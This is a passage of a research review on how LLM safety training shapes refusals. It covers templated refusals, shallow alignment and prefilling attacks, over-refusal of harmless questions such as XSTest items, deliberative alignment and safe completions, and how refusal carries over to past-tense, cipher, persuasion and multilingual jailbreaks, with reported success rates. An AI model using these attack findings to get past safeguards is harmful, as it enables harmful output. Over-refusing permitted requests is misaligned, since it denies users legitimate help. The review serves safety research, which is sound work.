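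*ESSA*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tries to reduce over-refusal and multi-turn jailbreaks together. It is the only one of the three methods that starts from a written policy, a constitution whose three levels set general priorities and rules of interpretation. A language model then develops a short set of safety rules for each combination of subject and task. Several judges assess the rules, and the method removes redundant ones. A generator writes reasoning and responses under these rules, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on this output.

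The *ESSA* abstract claims improvements on several safety measures and small, mixed changes in general ability, but it gives no separate rate for multi-turn attacks. Such a rate would mean little unless some of the test conversations came from an attack that was not used to produce the training data, as the results for SafeMTData show.

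## Why do generated refusals come out narrow and formulaic?

Synthetic safety data can lack variety in its responses as well as in its requests. Thousands of different requests can get nearly the same refusal. For example, Guan and colleagues show o1 answering a request for help forging a parking placard with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." and an encoded request about untraceable payments with "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

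OpenAI asked for refusals like these. The style guidelines in its 2024 policy allow one sentence of apology and one sentence saying that the model can't comply. The refusal should mention the request only in abstract terms, such as "this" or "that request", and include nothing else, not even a suggestion that the user talk to a professional. Self-harm and regulated advice, such as medical or legal questions, have separate guidelines for longer safe completions. A generator that follows these rules has very little room for variety, which means that much of the template comes from the policy writers' choices rather than the generator's limits.

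One-sentence refusals are a reasonable choice in some ways, because they can't leak harmful details or lecture the user, and a judge can check them easily.

Two other pressures narrow the refusals further. First, a single model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other more than different people's answers do, as the studies of harmless writing tasks found. Second, the judge scores answers against the style guidelines. If 70% of a generator's refusals fit the template, and the judge keeps 95% of those but only half of the rest, the template's share of the data rises to about 82%. If the same judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it pushes the model further toward the template.

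The grading table that Mu and colleagues used for OpenAI's rule-based rewards lists a short apology as "Required" in an outright refusal, so a refusal that politely gave its reasons without apologising would presumably have scored lower. Guan and colleagues found that adherence to the refusal style rose from 0.69 in o1-preview to 0.79 in o1. They suspect the judge model's reward caused the increase, since o1-preview had been trained without it.

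But templated refusals are older than deliberative alignment. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on harmless questions. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models' refusals were often long and varied.

### How deep does the training go?

If nearly every refusal starts the same way, a model can reduce its training error by learning when to produce that opening, without learning anything about the rest of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is largely what safety training did to the small Llama 2 and Gemma models they studied, which date from 2023 and 2024.

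On 330 harmful requests, the Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings, the researchers made the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers.

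The researchers then compared each safety-trained model with its pretrained version on a set of harmful answers. At each token, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so training had changed the models' behaviour mainly at the start of an answer.

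The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor while the second stays close to 1. The model then refuses reliably as long as its answers start in the usual way. If an answer opens without a refusal, the safety training does little to discourage the model from continuing.

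Qi and colleagues fixed the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained Llama model write the rest. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five fixed tokens and 57.0% with forty. Chance can also produce an unusual opening. When the researchers sampled answers under many randomness settings, the rate was 54.9%.

Training data also has a gap in the responses it covers. People who write example answers don't normally start giving harmful instructions and then stop to refuse, and a generator following OpenAI's style guidelines would not either. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap when a model always opens with a refusal, because the model never produces a harmful opening and so is never rewarded for recovering from one. Human-written and generated data both have this gap, so the generator isn't the cause, although nothing leads it to fill the gap.

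To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came at the start of the answer, as usual. Otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to break off and refuse. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other abilities. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

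| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the answer fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new examples helped most against the attack they resembled, and attacks using added text still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. The results for DERTA showed that training a model to break off a harmful answer doesn't reliably stop requests spread over several turns either.

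A second experiment supports the same explanation. Fine-tuning the original model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers strongly limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

Later methods also try to extend safety training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses unsafe text at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead takes a partly written answer and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's activations at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than its activations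 at the last written word, and the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. This suggests the models can often detect that an answer has become harmful, but don't use this information as they continue writing.

### Why do models refuse harmless questions?

Templated refusals may also contribute to over-refusal, which Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to measure. The test contains 250 harmless questions of ten types that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. Some use a word with two meanings, some use figures of speech, and others ask about violence in a video game or in history. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request unsafe, so a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything.

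The researchers read every answer themselves. With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, even though it recognised that this was a game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

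Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "killing" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suggest that such words may have appeared almost entirely in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not inspect that data. The safety data can't be the only factor, because removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14% without any retraining. XSTest contains only short, single-turn questions in English, so a good score on it has limited meaning.

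Comparing these models gives no sign that templated refusals cause over-refusal. GPT-4 worded almost every refusal the same way but refused few harmless questions, while Llama 2 gave longer and more varied refusals but refused many. However, the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more direct test. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and used a language model to rewrite the refusals in several ways while keeping the requests the same. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful test requests taken from AdvBench.

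| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Standard refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, with the refusal sentence at the end | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
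| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% |

The polite opening in the third row contains no apology or refusal, but it did nearly as much damage as the standard sentence. Using a fixed opening therefore seems to be part of the problem, probably because it lets the model treat safety examples as a separate kind of request with its own kind of answer. Using 15 different refusal sentences recovered half of the difference between the standard version and reasons alone. Asking the generator to vary its wording should help somewhat, but moving or removing the refusal sentence helped more.

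Kim and Kim also tested whether models connect the refusal sentence with particular words. They trained five models on refusals that gave only reasons, but included the refusal sentence whenever a request contained the word chosen for that model. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, while the four models trained with other words answered 88% or 90% of the same questions. The effect was less clear for "money". The share of questions answered fell from 60% to 36% in the model trained with that word, but it also fell to 42% in the other four, so most of the drop was unrelated to the chosen word. With only 50 questions per word, the smaller differences are unreliable.

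Removing the refusal sentence reduced safety only slightly in these tests. Compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%, and the average harmful response rate on four jailbreak tests was 20%, compared with 21% for the standard version. However, the main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and little safety data. A production model trained on far more examples might depend less on the opening sentence.

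Explicit refusals may also matter more for models that take actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer for a user. Removing 81 examples of explicit refusal from the training data reduced the share of attacks the agent avoided from 66.3% to 13.0%. The examples of completed tasks didn't teach the agent when to stop. However, the measure also counts an attack as avoided if the agent fails at the task, so it doesn't show exactly what the agent learned.

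### Fewer refusals with the same template

Deliberative alignment kept the one-sentence refusal, but the resulting models refused fewer permitted requests than GPT-4o. Guan and colleagues measured this with XSTest and two test sets of their own. One contains requests to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that the user supplies, which the policy allows even when it would forbid the model to write the text itself. The other contains a mix of requests that the policy allows. The table gives the share of permitted requests that each model did not refuse.

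| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.88 | 0.976 | 0.93 |
| Permitted transformations | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Other requests the policy allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

So the template can't be the whole cause of over-refusal. A model that reasons first can work out what the user wants and which rule applies before it commits to an opening. This would help most with the transformation requests, where the correct answer depends on a policy exception and the text itself may look alarming.

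It is less clear whether the new safety data reduced over-refusal. In an experiment on a version of o1-mini, adding the data increased over-refusal compared with no safety training. Some of o1's advantage over GPT-4o may therefore come from its ability to reason. o1-preview also did better than o1 on two of the three tests, even though it followed the refusal style less closely. This would fit the idea that rewarding a fixed style has a downside, but OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

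### Grading the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI described a method for training a very different kind of refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to choose between refusing and complying makes it depend too much on the user's apparent intent. Their example is two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The refusal-trained o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

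The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, builds on deliberative alignment but lets the model answer fully, give a safe completion that stays general, or refuse with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. The old style guidelines had forbidden this kind of additional content. A model asked about the parking placard might now decline to help forge one and explain how to apply for a real one.

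In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With some invented scores, a bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a good explanation and a lawful alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, while a full answer to a dangerous request has *s* = 0 and gets no reward. The one-sentence template is now a poor strategy. But a helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy, with *s* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.9, gets 0.45, so the method can favour a mild violation over an unhelpful refusal.

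OpenAI compared two models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The models were meant to differ only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on requests where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious requests were more helpful by more than a point on a four-point scale.

The helpfulness result comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score. The human evaluation is more convincing, because the reviewers judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. On requests related to illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third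 lower for the new model.

The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 shows larger improvements, including safety gains of 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. On requests about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so the training method can't explain all of the improvement.

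In the controlled comparison, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably mild, as one would expect from the reward formula. Most of the results come from OpenAI's own automated graders. The requests came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the results don't directly measure resistance to deliberate jailbreaks.

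An outside test, *DUAL-Bench* (2025), was less favourable. It tested models that take both images and text, and found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions but averaged only 7.9%. The smallest GPT-5 model did best, at 12.9%, but was the least stable when the researchers slightly altered the inputs. *DUAL-Bench* interprets this as a sign that small models learn a superficial pattern of safe completion. If so, developers could end up replacing a short refusal template with a longer one, in which every refusal gives the same warning and list of alternatives.

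### Research in 2026

Recent work no longer treats the short refusal as the obvious goal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives, although its own method keeps a clear refusal and adds constructive content to it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that how often a model refused harmless requests barely predicted how easily attackers could get harmful answers from it. Developers may therefore be able to reduce one failure without worsening the other. Refusal behaviour was also stable within each model family across generations and sizes, which suggests that it depends more on post-training than on architecture. The audit also found that models protected some demographic groups less than others. It tentatively attributes this to gaps in the training data, but could not confirm the cause from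 the models' behaviour.

Developers can also reward a model directly for not over-refusing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) sets the reward on harmless requests by averaging a helpfulness score with GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. GPT-5-mini's instructions describe a refusal partly by its stock phrases, so it might miss a refusal that gives only reasons, like those in the experiments by Kim and Kim. Relying on stock phrases can also cause the opposite mistake. In 2023, a program that Röttger and colleagues used to search for them counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the advice began by saying sorry about the hamster.

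## Can a model refuse correctly in forms its safety data never contained?

The o1-mini experiment by Guan and colleagues is the strongest evidence that refusal may carry over to new forms of request, at least in models that reason before they answer. If it did not, a developer would need training examples in every language, encoding and style that the model can read.

### Training without the missing forms

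Guan and colleagues trained three versions of o1-mini in a reduced training setup. The first received no safety data, the second received safety data with all non-English examples and all encoded examples removed, and the third received the full safety dataset. The second version was still trained on other languages and encodings in pretraining and in later non-safety training, so it had learned to process these forms but had no safety examples in them.

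The encoding test used 250 forbidden requests, each encoded in several ways. A version passed on a request only if it refused every encoded variant. For the multilingual test, the researchers translated jailbreaks into various languages and measured how often each version refused.

| Safety data | Encoded attacks refused | Multilingual attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% ± 6 | 44% ± 1 |
| No non-English or encoded examples | 97% ± 2 | 69% ± 1 |
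| Everything | 95% ± 3 | 68% ± 1 |

The second version refused encoded attacks far more often than the first, although its safety data contained no encoded text. It must have carried refusal over from plain English examples. Adding the missing examples made no measurable difference. The margins match 95% intervals for a test of this size. Within them, the extra data could have helped by at most about two percentage points on encoded attacks and one on multilingual attacks. The margins don't account for chance differences between training runs.

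But adding the data didn't fix the remaining failures either. The second version failed to refuse 31% of the multilingual attacks and the third 32%, though not necessarily the same ones. This is possibly because the attacks were jailbreaks as well as translations. If a jailbreak also works in English, training on more refusals in French is unlikely to stop it. Guan and colleagues give no result for the same jailbreaks in English, so we can't tell how many of the failures had anything to do with language. The second version already refused nearly 100% of the encoded attacks, so extra data could hardly have improved it there.

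The experiment tested one small model from one developer and used known types of encoding. Guan and colleagues don't name the languages, so the result may not apply to Zulu or Hausa. They also don't say how many non-English and encoded examples the full dataset contained. If there were only a few, removing them would have had little effect anyway.

Neither test included harmless requests, so the results show that refusal carried over, but not whether the model could still tell harmful encoded requests from harmless ones. The researchers did not measure over-refusal separately for encoded or translated requests.

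### Why might reasoning help?

A model that answers without a chain of thought must connect an encoded request directly with refusal, which plain English examples may not teach it to do. A reasoning model can first write out the request in plain English and then apply the rule it learned from English examples. In one chain of thought that Guan and colleagues published, o1 decodes a request letter by letter, works out that the user wants to hide payments from the police, checks the policy and refuses.

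This means that the refusal rate *r* in the formula for attack success, c(1 − r), can carry over from plain requests. If the model refuses 98% of forbidden requests in plain English and always writes out the plain version of an encoded request before deciding, the attack success rate for an encoding can't exceed 2%, however well the model reads it.

According to *RAPO* (2026), once a model has decoded a request and written in its chain of thought that the request is harmful, that judgement becomes part of the text from which it predicts its answer, which makes a refusal more likely. Guan and colleagues also found that o1 resisted more jailbreaks when they allowed it more reasoning, while its over-refusal rate stayed roughly the same.

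If this account is right, reasoning should help most with disguises that the model can undo, such as ciphers and translations. It should help less with persuasive arguments, which are already in plain language and don't need decoding. It won't help with a local harm that the policy omits and the model doesn't know about.

### Do short refusals teach shortcuts?

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared short refusals with reasoned ones on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained two versions of each model, both using 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. One version learned to give short refusals. The other learned from responses that GPT-4o wrote under guidelines to work in steps, rate the safety of each step and check those ratings before answering. The researchers removed the guidelines before training,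 as in deliberative alignment. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | 8B, short refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, short refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| SelfCipher | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

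The training data contained only plain requests, so the last four rows test forms that were new to the models. Despite its name, SelfCipher is the plain-language version of the CipherChat attack, so the test covers new styles of request but not encodings or other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. A short refusal is so easy to learn that the model can connect it with superficial features of the training requests, which a jailbreak may lack. Their analysis of the 8B model's internal activations fits this explanation. After training on short refusals, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but the jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful requests. After training on reasoning, almost all the attacks were separate from the helpful requests.

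They also argue that the models trained on short refusals already knew enough to resist the jailbreaks. When they sampled 128 answers to each attack and counted the attack as failed if any answer was safe, the attack success rate fell by an average of 60%. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would have a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 answers (1 − 0.95¹²⁸).

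Reasoning in steps was not enough by itself. In a smaller experiment, it cut SelfCipher's success rate from 50.0% to 2.5%, but the jailbreak templates' success rate fell only from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding safety ratings lowered the templates' rate to 11.0%, and requiring the model to check its ratings before answering lowered it to 4.5%. Without that check, the model sometimes rated its own step as completely unsafe and still gave the harmful answer.

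With the same base model and method, the failures also depended heavily on the generator and its instructions. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model replaced GPT-4o as the generator, the trained 8B model answered 18.0% of plain harmful requests and 64.0% of harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Adding guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and cultural context reduced these rates to 2.0% and 34.0%.

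Methods that don't teach the model to reason, such as RR and LAT, can also make refusal carry over. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after the reasoning training, but only 4% of the time against RR and 2% against LAT. Human testers often broke both defences over several turns, however, so these low rates don't guarantee general resistance.

In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tried to produce good reasoning data without an expensive reasoning model. In their AIDSAFE method, several copies of an ordinary language model take turns correcting and extending a chain of thought about five written policies. Another copy then removes repetitive or deceptive steps. An automated grader rated this reasoning more faithful to the policies than reasoning written in one pass (4.27 against 3.85 out of 5), but the final responses scored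 almost the same (4.91 against 4.85).

Kumarage and colleagues report that fine-tuning two small models on this data made them safer on unfamiliar requests and more resistant to 12 jailbreak templates. But they compared these models with ones trained on the answers in an existing dataset, so some of the improvement may have come from better answers rather than from the reasoning.

### Deliberative alignment on open models

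Other researchers have rebuilt deliberative alignment on open models but have not repeated OpenAI's removal of non-English and encoded data. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to generate training data for six smaller student models. A larger or safer generator did not always produce a safer student. Training on a very small generator's reasoning also badly damaged general ability. The strongest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost about half its performance on general tests when a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated its data.

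The students learned to reason about safety but kept some of their old behaviour. On many requests where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the student's internal activations for unsafe answers were more like those of the original model before safety training. They then sampled eight answers to each request and chose the one that least resembled the original model. Compared with sampling one answer, this reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat on general tests.

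This suggests that the new reasoning does not fully replace the old behaviour, so a model may be able to refuse a new form of request but not do so every time. However, the same classifier graded the tests and filtered the training data, so any blind spot in it would affect both.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tested whether training on safety reasoning about plain harmful requests carries over to jailbreaks missing from the training data. The training substantially lowered the success rates of three such attacks, including requests in the past tense. It helped less on the more varied WildJailbreak collection, and training on an entire safety-reasoning dataset gave a similar result. *Self-Jailbreaking* concludes that the training needs to include adversarial requests, so at this scale, safety reasoning did not remove the need for such examples.

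### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

The explanation based on decoding assumes that the model uses its chain of thought to decide whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this assumption on four open reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95 at ranking refused requests above answered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the outcome was largely predictable before the model had written any reasoning.

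A second experiment cut off the reasoning after a fifth of its usual length and sampled eight final answers. The eight answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, so the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. When each model was compared with and without reasoning, the usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. A minority of the chains of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, and most of those switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

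Many requests are easy to judge, so predictability doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. The study also pooled many kinds of request, so its averages don't show what happens with encoded ones, whose harm may become clear only after decoding. A model might decode a simple cipher internally before writing anything, but an unfamiliar cipher should be harder. Applying the same tests to encoded requests would show whether the chain of thought is responsible for the result in OpenAI's experiment.

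Ri and colleagues also tested six methods for training safer reasoning, including STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on a policy. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 reduced compliance with a difficult set of harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 45.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, it raised compliance with the harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7% and reduced refusals of harmless ones from 44.9% to 14.8%. None of the 24 combinations of model and method reduced both rates.

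General reasoning ability does not seem to be enough either. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two Phi-4 reasoning models had strong results on ordinary reasoning tests but did much worse on safety tests than models trained specifically to reason about safety.

### Are detailed rules better than varied cases?

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to cite written rules, but those rules can be too broad. For example, a rule against generating cyberattacks would make a model refuse to help an instructor who wants students to attack a practice website on their own computers. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared detailed rules with short general rules accompanied by example cases.

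Jin and colleagues first put the rules or cases in the prompt, without any training. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of PAIR, the automated attack, rose from 44.4% to 78.3% with detailed rules and to 72.2% with cases. On Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, it fell from 84.0% to 55.8% with detailed rules and to 48.4% with cases. Detailed rules also made all the models less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers think that a long list encourages the model to look for a matching rule, so it refuses harmless requests that resemble a listed hazard and misses harmful ones that don't.

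They then fine-tuned both models on 500 examples. The table shows the success rates of PAIR and PAP, which uses persuasion.

| Training responses | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Short refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
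| Reasoning from cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules against both attacks on both models, although the difference for PAIR on Deepthought was tiny. The case-based version also had shorter rules, so the improvement may have come from either change.

Short refusals did best in three of the four comparisons, which seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues. But they also made the models refuse many more harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything will resist most attacks without having learned to refuse correctly. The 500 examples here seem to have contained only hazardous requests, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed in 30,000 helpful examples.

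Jin and colleagues then developed CADA, which uses reinforcement learning on reasoning the model generates from cases. They report that it improves safety and reduces over-refusal. Their earlier comparisons used much smaller models, little data, and fine-tuning without a reinforcement learning stage, so they don't overturn OpenAI's result. If varied cases do teach better than long rules, a developer still has to make sure the generator produces a wide enough range of cases.

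### Can refusal carry over without reasoning?

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that correct refusal can carry over between languages. They fine-tuned several open models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages and tested them in 60, so at least 16 of the test languages were absent from the training data. The models' safety improved nearly as much in those languages as in the ones they were trained on. Across all 60 languages, the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.9% to 1.7%.

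This generalisation is easier than the one in OpenAI's experiment, because a new language is more likely to resemble one of 44 languages than English alone. The Llama model's over-refusal rate also rose from 4.5% to 14.1%, though a further stage of training lowered it to 5.3%. Native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so these figures may overstate over-refusal.

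Existing open models vary widely in how consistently they refuse harmful requests across languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of 200 harmful requests in English but 13.7% of their translations. Qwen3.5-27B answered less than 1% of either, while Llama 3.3 70B answered more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). The comparison doesn't vary the safety data, so it can't show whether Qwen's refusals carried over from English or its developer trained them separately.

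### Is safe behaviour harder to carry over than ability?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safety can be harder to generalise even with perfect training. They studied agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, and trained them to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Their theory concerns how sharply the correct behaviour changes when the task changes slightly. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which for a function *f* from tasks to behaviour is the largest possible value of

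‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

for any two different tasks *x* and *y*. A larger value generally makes it harder to predict the right behaviour on a new task from a few known ones.

In a simple mathematical control problem, the constant for safe behaviour is provably at least *k* times the constant for behaviour that ignores safety, where *k* depends on the system under control. In some systems *k* is very large, but in others it is below 1, so the bound doesn't establish that safety is harder. In simulations of the control problem, the constant for safe behaviour was consistently higher, even in systems where the bound doesn't establish this.

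Slutzky and colleagues also tested a simulated drone and a language model that entered customer records. The table gives the error in imitating each teacher, measured on a different scale in each setting.

| Setting and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, avoiding dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone, coping with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Drone, ignoring safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
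| Customer records, safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records, ignoring safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the customer-records setting, the safe teacher had to take steps such as warning the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The error rose by 57% on new tasks with this teacher, but by only 7% with the teacher that ignored safety. The language model had only 1 billion parameters, so a larger one might learn the safe behaviour more easily.

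Refusal may generalise more easily than safe agent behaviour, because the same short refusal works for every forbidden request, whereas a safe agent needs different precautions for different tasks. But a small change in wording can separate an allowed request from a forbidden one, as the paired questions in XSTest show. Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation, while deliberative alignment adds reinforcement learning, which lets the model practise on requests without copying a teacher.

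## Does generating new data for a known gap close it?

Models often refuse forms of request that the safety data omits, but some gaps remain. A developer who finds one can try targeted regeneration, generating examples of the missing form and retraining the model on them. The retrained model might then refuse the attack it was trained on but answer a slightly altered version. It might also resist a whole family of attacks but fail against a different family. Retraining can also make the model refuse harmless requests or lose something it learned earlier.

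### Questions about the past

In 2024, many leading models refused harmful requests in the present tense but answered them when they were reworded as questions about how people had done such things in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured this gap with 100 harmful requests. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, and counted the attack as a success if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones (57% with a single attempt). The past-tense rate was 65% with a second judge that required specific details. Future-tense versions had lower success rates, 61% on GPT-4o and 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

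They then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which the past-tense attack had succeeded 74% of the time. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics each version of the model refused.

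| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were therefore enough to nearly eliminate the attack, although with only 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The improvement carried over to harmful requests that were not in the training data. In the 2% mixture, attack success fell by 50 percentage points while over-refusal rose by only three, so the improvement was not just a general reluctance to answer. In the 30% mixture, general reluctance could explain much more of the result.

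Every mixture contained 394 refusals, so the mixtures differed only in the amount of ordinary data. The 2% mixture had about 19,300 ordinary conversations and the 30% mixture had about 900. Over-refusal rose because ordinary conversations became scarce, which suggests that a developer with plenty of them could close the gap with less over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also expect more data to improve the trade-off.

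They did not test the repaired models on future-tense requests, so the repair may work only for the past tense. They also did not check whether the models still answered harmless questions about the past. Their harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, whereas XSTest includes questions about historical violence. A model trained on hundreds of past-tense questions, all paired with refusals, could easily become less useful to a history student.

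The policy makes this gap hard to close. OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour, as Guan and colleagues describe them, allow a model to discuss crime historically, so a past-tense version of a forbidden request resembles a permitted one. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time on o1-preview, as judged by GPT-4. In the successful cases, summaries of the model's reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful, but the model answered because the question was about history. Many of these answers were too general to help an attacker much, and some may have been within the rules. New training data can't settle such cases until someone decides how much historical detail the policy allows.

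### A thousand variants from one example

A developer may learn of a new attack from a single conversation. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could generate enough similar attacks from one such example to train a defence.

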